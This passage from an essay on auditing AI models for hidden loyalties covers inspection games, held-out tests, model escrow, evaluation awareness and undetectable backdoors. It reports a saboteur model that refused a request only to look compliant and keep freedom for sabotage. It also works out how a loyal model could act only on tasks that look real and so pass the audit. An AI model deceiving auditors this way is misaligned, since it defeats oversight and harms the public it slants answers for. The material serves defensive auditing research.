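Suppose the camps audit in spring with probability *s*. On average, they score *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1 if she uses the loyalty in spring and −*s* if she waits. The two are equal when *s* = 1/3, and the camps then score −1/3 whatever she does. Any other value of *s* would let her choose an option that leaves them worse off. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives this solution as a case of a general formula for any number of periods, inspections and intended violations.

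The camps can tell her that they will audit in spring with probability 1/3, because she gains nothing by knowing it. They must not tell her the result of the draw. If she knew they would audit in spring, she would wait until autumn, and if she knew they would not, she would use the loyalty in spring. The camps would score −1 in both cases.

Announcing the probability can even help the auditors. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) say in *Inspection games* that inspections naturally suit this kind of leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. The inspected party cannot do the same because, as Maschler (1966) observed in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, someone who has promised to obey the rules cannot openly threaten to break them. The chief executive is in this position, since she denies that any loyalty exists.

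To see the benefit, suppose catching her also hurts the auditors, perhaps because the scandal damages trust in every model they have cleared. They now score −1/2 when they catch her and −1 when she succeeds. She scores 1 if she succeeds and −1 if they catch her. If each side must guess what the other will do, then by von Stengel's formulas she uses the loyalty in spring two times out of three, and the auditors score −2/3 on average.

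If the auditors instead commit to using a public "roulette wheel" that triggers a spring audit with probability 1/3, or very slightly more, her best choice is to wait. She then succeeds only if the auditors have already used their audit in spring, and their average score rises to −1/3. They need the wheel because, if they expected her to behave in spring, they would be tempted to save their audit, and she would know it. The camps could use their joint random number as the wheel.

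Von Stengel also suggests replacing the fixed number of inspections with an overall frequency, so that the inspected party never knows that no inspections are left. A separate random draw would then decide whether each release is audited. Let *D* be the chance that the auditors both audit a given release and catch a loyalty in it. If the developer gains 1 from success and loses *b* from exposure, she loses on average by using the loyalty when *D* × *b* is greater than 1 − *D*.

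Under this condition, whether audits deter her depends heavily on how often the test catches a loyalty. Take the earlier detection rates. If the camps audit every release and catch a loyalty 26% of the time, they deter her only if she would lose about 2.9 times as much from exposure as she stands to gain. If they catch it 0.3% of the time, she would have to lose about 330 times as much. The auditors don't know what the loyalty is worth to her, so these figures can help them choose which kind of test is worth running but can't show that she would be deterred.

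### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

In arms control, an inspector may want to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real nuclear warhead, while the host, who owns it, refuses to reveal the design. Under earlier proposals, an electronic device would remove the sensitive parts of the measurements. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* notes that the inspector could use such a device to steal secrets, and the host could use it to make a harmless object look like a warhead.

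Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed a method that never produces the sensitive measurement. The inspector compares the test item with a reference item that both sides accept as genuine, by sending neutrons through each onto an array of detectors. In the procedure described in slides by Glaser (2015), the host secretly preloads two arrays with a "negative" of the reference item's image. The inspector then chooses at random which array to use on which item. If the items match and the host has loaded both arrays honestly, the negative and the new image add up to a uniform result, which reveals nothing about the design.

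A host who wants to pass off a fake could load one array with the fake's own negative, hoping that the inspector will use it on the fake. Half the time the inspector will use it on the genuine item instead, and the images will not cancel. The host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round and a 1-in-32 chance over five, which gives the inspector about 97% confidence (the slides give 95%). If the inspector announced the choice before the host loaded the arrays, the host could match each array to its item and a fake would always pass. Drawing the audit tasks before the company freezes its model is the same mistake.

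The inspector can make the random choice alone, because an honest host gets a uniform result whichever array goes on which item. The company has more reason to care which tasks are chosen, since a hostile camp could pick the ones on which the model happens to do badly, so the audit needs a random number that both sides help generate.

The 2014 results came from calculations. In a later experiment, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues compared real objects without revealing sensitive information about them, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. The scheme is therefore further from routine use than election audits are.

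It also depends on having a genuine reference item, and auditors have no general assistant that everyone agrees is free of hidden loyalties. The last step of the audit is a closer parallel, with the frozen model as the reference and the model customers use as the test item. The auditors want to know only whether the two are the same, and the company can let them check this without showing them the weights.

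## Held-out tests and tests devised later

A random draw from a published pool fails if the company can prepare the chief executive's model for the whole pool. To avoid this, the two camps could write 400 tasks, publish 200 and keep the other 200 to themselves. The question, the suspected principals, the method and the pass threshold would stay public, so outsiders could still criticise most of the audit. An honest company could also use the 200 published tasks to look for accidental favouritism.

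Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend a similar division for AI benchmarks. They cite the SAT, the American college admission test, whose publisher keeps current questions secret but releases the specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They would also keep the scoring thresholds secret. In a loyalty audit it makes more sense to publish the threshold, because doing so holds the camps to their agreement and gives the company little useful information, since the company wants the gap as close to zero as possible whatever the threshold is.

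### Comparing published and withheld tasks

Suppose the model passes a task if it treats the chief executive no better than the other four executives. It passes 99% of the published tasks and 90% of the withheld ones, which means 2 failures against 20. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.99 × 0.01/200 + 0.90 × 0.10/200) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The gap of 9 points is about four times as large. If the two parts were equally hard for the model, 22 failures would split this unevenly in favour of the published part less than once in 10,000 audits. The likeliest explanation is that training has fitted the model to the published tasks.

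Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. With rates of 99% and 96%, the difference is about 1.9 standard errors, and a difference that large occurs by chance about one time in twenty. The camps would need about 860 tasks in each part for a 3-point gap to reach four standard errors.

Even a large gap doesn't prove a secret loyalty. A company that used the published tasks to remove accidental favouritism, as the camps invited it to, could produce the same figures. Published tasks can also get into the training data by accident. Truong and colleagues mention that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older ones. Whatever caused the gap, auditors should disregard the 99% and judge the model by the 90%.

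The withheld tasks can also show how far training on the published ones carries over. If an earlier version of the model failed 30% of the tasks in each part, the company's training has cut the failure rate by 29 percentage points on the published tasks and by 20 on the withheld ones. About two thirds of the favouritism on the withheld tasks therefore disappeared without direct training on them. Because these tasks are of the same kind as the published ones, the result doesn't show whether the training carries over to other kinds, such as translation.

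All of this assumes that the two parts are equally hard, which auditors cannot take for granted. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems with puzzles most people can solve, accepts a new high score from an outside entrant only if the results on public and hidden puzzles roughly agree. It allows a difference of up to 3 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2, its second set of puzzles, but 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier than the hidden ones, and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3, where the public puzzles are harder.

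The camps can match the two parts by writing all 400 tasks first and then splitting them at random. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a safety test whose organisers worked in a similar order, collecting more than twice the prompts they needed and then dividing them into a public and a hidden set. The camps should also try both parts on other developers' models before publishing anything.

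| Pass rate, published | Pass rate, withheld | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | Training has fitted the model to the published tasks, and some favouritism remains. |
| 90% | 90% | There is no sign of such training, and the model favours the chief executive in both parts. |
| 99% | 99% | The model treats her fairly on tasks of these kinds, or it recognises both parts as a test, or the withheld tasks have leaked. |

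Equal rates therefore can't show that the model has no loyalty, because it may treat her fairly on every kind of task in the test and still favour her on kinds that neither part includes. ARC Prize watches for leaks by tracking the gap between public and hidden scores over time. It treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the hidden puzzles have been exposed.

### How a withheld set wears out

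A company can learn from withheld tasks without seeing them, because it gains some information from each score it receives. Suppose it submits 20 versions of the model that would each pass 90% of all possible tasks of this kind but fail on different ones. With 200 withheld tasks, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average. If the company releases that version, about four points of its score will be due to luck, and further rounds of selection would add more.

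The camps can slow this down by limiting submissions and by reporting only whether the model passed. A score out of 200 has 201 possible values, while a verdict has two or three, so the company learns less from a verdict. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial solution called the "reusable holdout". It adds random noise and reveals a result from the hidden data only when that result differs noticeably from the one on the public data, which keeps the hidden data useful for many more queries.

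The tasks may also leak during the test. Truong and colleagues point out that a person who sits the SAT remembers few of the questions, whereas a company that runs its own model receives the full text of every prompt and can store it. The auditors can prevent this by running the model on their own machines, if the company gives them the weights. Otherwise they depend on the company's promise to delete the prompts.

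Some testers never release their withheld items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology often keeps the data for its face recognition tests secret even after an evaluation, according to Truong and colleagues. This keeps the data usable for longer, but outsiders can never check them.

The camps could instead publish the 200 withheld tasks after each audit and use them as the public part of the next one. They would then need only 200 new tasks each time, and critics could eventually read everything the auditors had used. If the camps had sealed the tasks with a commitment, critics could also check that nobody had altered them. But the old and new tasks would come from different batches, so the camps would have to check again that they are equally hard.

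### Who keeps the withheld tasks

ARC Prize has two sets of hidden puzzles for its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 fully private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which it has to send to the companies' servers. The companies must agree not to retain the tasks, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

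Only a few trusted parties can see the fully private tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that these tasks determine the winners of the 2026 contest, while the public standings during the contest reflect semi-private scores. Contestants can therefore tune their entries to the standings without affecting the tasks that decide the prize. The 2026 contest is the last official competition that will use ARC-AGI-2.

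ARC Prize gets some of its money from AI laboratories whose models it tests. As of November 2026, its policy is to disclose all donors and give them no access to the hidden tasks. Staff and board members with an interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about testing it. Outsiders still have to trust the organisation to follow these rules, although a panel of academics reviews them.

FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI was still finalising those 50 at the time of writing, and OpenAI would receive only the problem statements for them. Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know about the arrangement. Epoch AI could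 not disclose OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before announcing its o3 model.

Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the FrontierMath problems, according to a statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the withheld problems.

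AILuminate, a test of how often chatbots give harmful answers, is the arrangement closest to what the two camps want. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, launched it in December 2024 with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 confidential ones for the official test, as AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported. In 2026 MLCommons still used 12,000 prompts of each kind per language. It had published results for English and French and was working on Chinese and Hindi.

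AILuminate's grading scale is public. A system earns "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating answers as a reference system, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. MLCommons runs the official test but also offers an online practice test with the same private evaluator. A developer can therefore learn which answers the evaluator marks as violating without seeing an official prompt. In a loyalty audit, a company with this kind of access could learn how slanted a summary can be before the graders stop calling it neutral, so the camps should keep the company from using their graders for practice.

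The camps should also keep ownership of their withheld tasks, whoever pays for them, and publish the contract. They wouldn't have to trust a single custodian as much if each held some tasks of its own.

### Samples stored for later tests

A withheld task can leak because it already exists. Anti-doping authorities also use tests that don't exist yet when an athlete competes. They store urine and blood samples and reanalyse them years later, when laboratories have better methods.

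The *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), the rulebook of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), allows further analysis of a stored sample that a laboratory has already reported as negative. Only WADA or the organisation that collected the sample may order this or permit another organisation to do so. WADA may also take a sample from a laboratory without notice, and nobody may challenge its judgement that it had good cause.

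The time limit for bringing a doping case was eight years and is now ten. *Prosecuting historic doping* quotes the rule from the 2015 code, under which the authorities must notify the athlete, or reasonably attempt to, within ten years of the alleged violation. The International Olympic Committee ended its re-analysis of samples from the 2008 Beijing Games because of the time limit, according to IOC (2017).

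The largest programme for a single Games covered London 2012. The International Testing Agency's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports that the authorities re-analysed 2,727 samples and found 73 violations. The IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. Reallocations outnumbered withdrawals because the athletes in second, third and fourth place may all move up when a gold medallist loses a medal. Most cases involved anabolic steroids that laboratories detected with a method unavailable in 2012.

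About 2.7% of the re-analysed samples led to a violation. This isn't an estimate of how many athletes doped, because the authorities chose samples partly by risk, using factors such as the sport, the country and information from investigations. Still, the 73 cases show that a first round of testing can miss violations that a better method finds in the same samples.

ITA (2026) reported in January that re-analysis of samples from the 2016 Rio Games was nearly complete and had produced ten positive results. The latest, announced that month, came from samples that laboratories had reported as negative in 2016. The agency concluded that athletes who dope "should never feel safe". In April, it said it would also keep samples from the 2026 Winter Games for up to ten years.

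### Putting a model in escrow

A company could similarly deposit a model with an escrow holder, a third party that keeps it under agreed terms. The deposit would contain the frozen model, its settings and the training records, including the data, the code, and logs showing who ordered each training run. Later auditors could use the model's published hash to confirm that they had the version customers used.

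A stolen copy of the weights could be very valuable, so the company would encrypt the deposit. The critic, the company's friend and the arbiter would each hold part of the key, and any two of them could open the deposit, so none could open it alone or block the other two. Giving one public body WADA's power to seize samples would be simpler but riskier, because a government that controlled the body could use that power selectively.

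Auditors can run a frozen model as often as they like without changing it, whereas each test of a urine sample uses up part of it. Rival auditors can also repeat one another's work on identical copies.

The later test might use better ways of reading a model's weights, or a more capable AI auditor than the agent in AuditBench. The company cannot train a deposited model against a method that nobody has invented. It could guess from published research which methods are likely and try to hide the loyalty from several of them, but it would have to do this before the deposit and could not check whether it had worked.

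Training records may be as useful as the weights, since they could show whether someone installed a loyalty on purpose. Anti-doping cases can also rest on records. In November 2026, ITA announced sanctions against four Russian rowers based on WADA's investigations and data from a laboratory's information system. But a company could falsify its training logs before depositing them, and a hash would show only whether anyone changed them afterward.

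Tests devised later also lose some of the benefits of agreement in advance, because the camps cannot set a threshold for a method they have never seen. A critic could keep trying new methods until one happened to flag the model as disloyal, much as she could seal many criteria and open only one. Anti-doping authorities limit a related problem by fixing the rule at the start and changing only the method. When they re-analysed the London samples, they looked for substances that were already banned in 2012.

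The camps could likewise settle the question and the suspected principals when the company makes the deposit. Later auditors would publish and register a method and a threshold before opening the escrow. To set the threshold fairly, they would need models of the same age, some with planted loyalties and some clean, because a method developed on newer models might give wrong results on an old one. The camps could put several of these in escrow alongside the chief executive's model.

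The prospect of a later test could deter her even if the present audit is weak. An audit that catches a loyalty 26% of the time deters her only if exposure would cost her nearly three times what she stands to gain. Suppose a loyalty that escapes the audit has a 50% chance of coming to light later, at the same cost to her. She then loses on average if exposure would cost her more than

0.74 ÷ (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5) ≈ 1.2

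times her gain. The 50% is invented, and she may care less about a penalty that is ten years away.

The public would also have to wait. If the model slants 10,000 answers a year and a suitable method arrives after five years, the model will have given 50,000 slanted answers before the auditors find out, unless customers have stopped using it by then. Athletes have the same problem. One of the positive results from Rio came from a finalist in the women's 200 metres. AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* (2026) names the fastest runner who missed that final as Ella Nelson of Australia, who never competed in another Olympic event.

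Officials who reallocate a medal still cannot rerun the race, and some decisions that a loyal model influences are just as hard to reverse. If the directors kept the chief executive because of a slanted briefing, she may have spent the years since choosing their successors. In the worst case, she or an ally in government will have gained power over the people who hold the key.

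## Why a hidden test can still miss a loyalty

Sealing the criterion, drawing tasks at random and withholding tasks all stop the company from training the chief executive's model on the tasks that decide the verdict, but they do not make those tasks better at exposing a loyalty. Researchers have run several audits in which the model could not prepare for the auditors' questions, and the results show how much of the difficulty remains without a leak.

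### What the auditors knew and what they found

Lamerton and Roger made three models loyal to one politician. At each of five levels of knowledge, they collected 30 answers per questioning technique from each model.

| Level | What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty, by model and technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
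| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 0% to 17% |
| 5 | Both the principal and the activation condition | 0% to 33% |

Each model did have the loyalty, and acted on it about 70% of the time in separate conversations that met the activation condition. The models had not been trained on the audit prompts, so a leak cannot explain the zeros. Zero in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, but the five techniques together give 150 answers per model at each level, which lowers that limit to about 2%.

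Auditors at level 3 found nothing even though they knew when the loyalty would show, while auditors at level 4 found something knowing only whom it served. A likely reason is that the activation condition involved the principal. An auditor who doesn't know which politician a model serves cannot easily pose as an extremist who wants to help that politician.

Across all five techniques, the three models revealed the loyalty in 3% to 6% of their answers at level 4. A rate this low can still be enough to detect the loyalty if clean models never give such answers. At 3.3%, a set of 150 answers has about a 99% chance of including at least one. The untrained versions of the models scored 0% at every level, so an auditor might conclude that one such answer proves a model has the loyalty.

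But real auditors could not get that clean zero. A second AI model had flagged 106 answers across the whole experiment, and Lamerton and Roger rejected 35 of them after checking each by hand against the loyalty they had planted. An answer counted only if it gave the right politician, condition and behaviour. They needed this rule because models under pressure often invent a hidden agenda to satisfy the questioner. If the chief executive's model said that it served her, the two camps could not check whether it had made this up, because they would not know what loyalty, if any, had been planted.

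Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios and holds long conversations with the model under test. At the first four levels, the trained and untrained models had similar scores. At level 5, the agent played the politician's angry supporters, who wanted to take drastic action. The smallest trained model encouraged them in 40% of the audits, compared with 70% for its untrained version. A small model may go along with whatever the user wants.

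Comparing principals worked better. When the fixed techniques named the true principal at level 5, the middle-sized model gave revealing answers 18% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% when they named one of four other politicians. This supports the camps' plan to compare the chief executive with four other executives. But a similar comparison with Petri at level 4 showed no meaningful difference because the loyalty hardly ever appeared, so a comparison can only help if the tasks bring out the behaviour.

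The two camps start at level 4 because the former employee has named a suspect. They also watch how the model does its work instead of asking it to confess, which may suit a loyalty that shows in ordinary summaries. Watching would not have exposed the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models, which would have treated every politician alike in 200 office tasks. Those models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and their loyalty was narrow, so the figures are weak evidence of how often auditors would catch a broad loyalty.

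### Two audits that succeeded

Auditors did better when they could examine more than a model's answers. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game, organised by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which one team gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model had learned of 52 fictional quirks in these systems, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, and had learned never to admit why it catered to them. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked about it, said that chocolate added depth of flavour.

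Four other teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. After a period of open investigation, they were told about one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed.

All the successful teams found the small set of training documents that described the quirks. They could then read the full list, or ask the model what it knew about reward models. One researcher on the quickest team found the documents in 90 minutes. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a single game with four teams, and notes that a real model's training data may contain no small set of documents that explains everything.

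The quickest team had used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret. An ordinary search of the training data for text about misbehaving AI found the same documents as the tool, even though the tool had seemed to extract something the model was hiding. The tool had a clearer advantage when the researchers started from an odd answer, a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data for that dish found only more recipes. But patterns linked to the reward models' quirks were active while the model wrote the recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they caused it to add chocolate. Auditors who had found one slanted summary about the chief executive could try the same method to learn why the model slanted it.

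Auditors would depend on the company for the training data. In the auditing game, the team that planted the objective supplied a representative sample of that data. A company that had planted a loyalty could leave out the documents it used to train the loyalty into the model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They prepared five versions of Claude, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 scenarios, and a human researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the other two.

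On its own, the agent would have caught only one of the three models. It had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, but its overall report didn't mention them, and their average scores were no worse than the harmless models'. All five models misbehaved in minor ways, which hid the few clear cases of sabotage. The researcher found those cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

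The camps' threshold has the same weakness because it relies on an average. The model gives 200 answers about the chief executive. If five of them are flagrantly slanted and the rest are fair, her share of favourable answers rises by 2.5 percentage points, and the model passes because the gap is under 5 points. One of the five could be the briefing for the directors who want to replace her. Both camps should calculate the gap and also read the most slanted answers, and they should agree beforehand on what a single flagrant answer would mean.

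The saboteurs were probably easier to catch than a secretly loyal model would be, because they had not learned to conceal what they were doing. One mentioned its hidden goal in its written reasoning after an employee demanded that it release another AI model without authorisation. It considered whether the demand was a test, and noted that refusing would make it look compliant and might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have recorded good behaviour.

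### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines sealed tasks and random draws in the same way. Both methods hide which tasks the auditors will use, but the saboteur only had to suspect that it was being tested. If a model recognises every task in a pool as a test, *f* in the detection formula for random draws is 1, even if the company never sees any of the tasks.

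*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model several questions about where each transcript came from. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.89 means roughly that, given a random test transcript and a random real one, the model has an 89% chance of rating the test as more test-like. The newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest. Claude's scores rose from 0.76 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Opus 4.6.

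In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 on a different collection of transcripts, and up to 0.95 for transcripts in which the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in several steps. The two collections differ too much to show how fast the ability is improving, but neither set of results suggests that models mistake tests for real use.

A model can use even an imperfect ability by being cautious. Suppose the chief executive's model favours her only when a task looks sufficiently real, and sets its standard so that it slips up on just 5% of test tasks. If its ratings of test tasks and real ones follow bell curves of equal width, this is what it could get away with:

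| Score for telling tests from real use | Test tasks on which it acts loyally | Real tasks on which it acts loyally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 5% | 26% |
| 0.89 | 5% | 54% |

This caution would reduce a model's gap in the audit from 20 points to about 1, so the model would pass easily. At a score of 0.89, it would still serve her in more than half of the real tasks where it had the chance.

This calculation assumes that the model uses its ability without being asked. Li and colleagues measured only what models could do when asked, and treat the result as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Their transcripts of real use also came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

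Auditors might hope to catch a model thinking about the test, as happened with the saboteur. Developers track how often models remark on being tested and report the rate in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Li and colleagues. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the rate as significantly higher than in earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model made such remarks so often.

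A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports that the model showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and didn't always put it into words. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar warning from that model's card. Opus 4.6 remarked less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell anyway.

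Heidari and colleagues looked for unspoken test recognition in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a simple measurement of internal activity separated test prompts from real conversations better than chance, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test prompts contained no sign that it had noticed the test. The prompts whose internal activity looked most test-like were generally not the ones the models commented on. In the Olmo 3 family, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the distinction already existed in the base model, before it had learned to act as an assistant. A company would therefore not need to teach its model to recognise tests.

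There is also evidence that models seldom change their behaviour when they notice a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition, and cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that remarked on a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the contexts compared. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reports only modest effects on behaviour, though it calls the trend worth watching.

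These findings are reassuring about ordinary models, which have little to hide. They are weaker evidence about the chief executive's model, because anyone who planted a loyalty in it would want it to behave well when tested. Ordinary models already have this ability, so the audit should not depend on the chief executive's model not using it.

Recognising a test can also make a clean model look bad. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a test because it realises that its actions have no consequences. A clean model might play along with an implausible boardroom scenario and help the chief executive crush her opponents. The comparison with four other executives gives some protection against this error, since the model would presumably play along for them as well.

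The camps can reduce the problem by making the tasks harder to recognise. Their invented documents are a weak point, because if the model can search the web and finds no trace of a motion to replace the chief executive, that is good evidence of a test. The camps could instead take real requests that users have agreed to share, changing only the names, or describe internal events that no outsider would have reported.

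The camps should also measure how easily a model can tell the audit tasks from real requests, as Li and colleagues recommend for safety tests in general. They could mix the two and ask the model to sort them. But a model with a hidden loyalty might pretend that it can't, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly. The camps could also ask several models from other companies. If those models can pick out the audit tasks, the chief executive's model probably can too, and the camps should give a pass less weight.

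Auditors with access to the weights can interfere with a model's recognition that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or removing patterns of internal activity associated with evaluation awareness changed behaviour relevant to safety. The camps could run their 200 tasks twice, once normally and once with such a pattern suppressed. If a gap in the chief executive's favour appeared only in the second run, they would have good reason to investigate, provided that the same interference did not produce gaps in clean models. They could not rely on this completely, because models can learn to conceal internal activity even from monitors they never encountered in training, as McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) showed in *Neural Chameleons*.

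### Backdoors that querying cannot find

The audits so far show that particular methods missed particular loyalties, and better methods might do better. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that any method is limited in what it can achieve against some backdoors. They considered a client who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The company wants to keep a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer for any input by slightly altering that input.

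Their first theorem concerns black-box access. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which much of everyday internet security also relies on. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a matching program can check. Under this assumption, any classifier can be given a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid signature. Someone who can query both the original and the backdoored version, but lacks the key and has only a realistic amount of computing power, has a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the two differ.

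Auditors therefore cannot assume that enough queries will eventually expose any hidden behaviour. Sealing the queries or drawing them at random does not help, because finding an input that triggers the behaviour would mean forging a signature. In the detection formula, *p* is practically zero for every task the auditors could write.

The second theorem, on white-box access, is more surprising but much narrower. For certain simple networks that use randomly chosen features, such as one type with a single hidden layer, the company can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with access to the complete network and its training data. The proofs need stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are to solve. For one type of network, the problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for the other, the problem is finding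 a faint pattern in random data.

A language model picks the next word from a fixed vocabulary, which makes it a kind of classifier, so the first theorem's reasoning extends fairly naturally to black-box audits of language models. But the theorem doesn't cover what an auditor might see in the weights, where a component that checks signatures might stand out. The second theorem doesn't apply to transformers, the far more complicated networks behind current language models, so it doesn't prove that a white-box audit of the chief executive's model must fail.

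The key also limits the backdoor's usefulness, because the proofs protect behaviour that stays dormant until somebody supplies it. To use the backdoor, the chief executive would need an accomplice to slip the right string into a complaint or a briefing request before the model read it, and the string might remain in the records. A model that looks for chances to help her in everyday work has to respond to ordinary text about her. Auditors can write such text too, so the theorem protects a loyalty less as it becomes broader and more useful.

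In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions, the company trains the network exactly as it promised and tampers only with the random numbers at the start. One defence they suggest is for several parties to generate those numbers together, as the two camps and the company would do for a random draw of tasks. Somebody would still have to verify that the company used those numbers and followed the agreed procedure, which is not yet practical for large language models.

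### A short list of suspects

A secret loyalty is in one respect easier to look for than flaws in general, because there are fewer possibilities to check. It always has a principal, and few people or states have both the means and the motive to be one. If the estimate of about 25 high-priority principals is right, auditors can test for each by name, which would bring them to level 4 for whichever one the model is loyal to.

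The same reasoning suggests two further advantages. A principal who succeeds at one company is unlikely to have succeeded at all of them, so auditors can give the same documents to several companies' models and look for the one that differs. This might not work if a state has people in several companies. Also, once auditors have traced a loyalty to the person who installed it, the companies can shut that person out, whereas an accidental flaw may return in the next model. But it would be hard to exclude a chief executive who controls her own company.

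Lamerton and Roger agree that auditors can in principle verify a loyalty by trying every combination of principal and activation condition and comparing the results with those for other people. They expect even a moderately broad search to be prohibitively expensive. For example, testing 25 principals under 40 plausible conditions, with 20 automated audits per combination, would take 20,000 audits. Testing 2,000 principals, enough to include the companies' technical insiders, would take 1.6 million.

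The smaller figure is more manageable than it sounds, since Anthropic's agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for a single exercise. False alarms may be the greater obstacle. Testing 25 principals under 40 conditions gives 1,000 combinations, and a test that wrongly flags 1% of them would produce ten accusations against a clean model. The camps would have to reproduce every positive result on new tasks before believing it.

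The figure of 40 conditions is also invented, and auditors have no way to find the real one. They can list the suspected principals because they know who has power over AI companies, but they have no similar way to work out when a loyalty will show. It might depend on the user's opinions, a date, a city or the kind of document. The short list of principals therefore helps most against a broad loyalty, which shows under many conditions. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors testing for a narrow loyalty still had to get through a great many unrevealing answers, even when they had the right name.

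Auditors can look for a loyalty in the training data without knowing the principal's name or the condition that triggers the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rate how concerning they were, from 1 to 5. In a set where one conversation in eight taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations rated most concerning taught it. In the set with the smallest share, about 3%, one of the three rated most concerning did. The fixed techniques revealed the loyalty in at most 3% of answers from the models trained on these sets, even when the auditors knew the principal.

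These numbers are small, and the task was fairly easy because the conversations encouraged violence and sabotage. Conversations that taught a model to go easy on the chief executive would look like ordinary summaries, and someone reading them one at a time might find nothing wrong. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attackers could prepare data that escapes this kind of monitoring.

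The list of suspects can make such data easier to find. The camps could collect everything in the training data that mentions the chief executive and compare it with what mentions the other four suspects. If the examples that taught the model to summarise consistently left out criticism of her and kept criticism of them, the comparison would show the pattern even if no single example looked suspicious. The company could defeat this check by giving the auditor a clean set of data and training the model on a different one.

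## What rival auditors lose when criteria stay hidden

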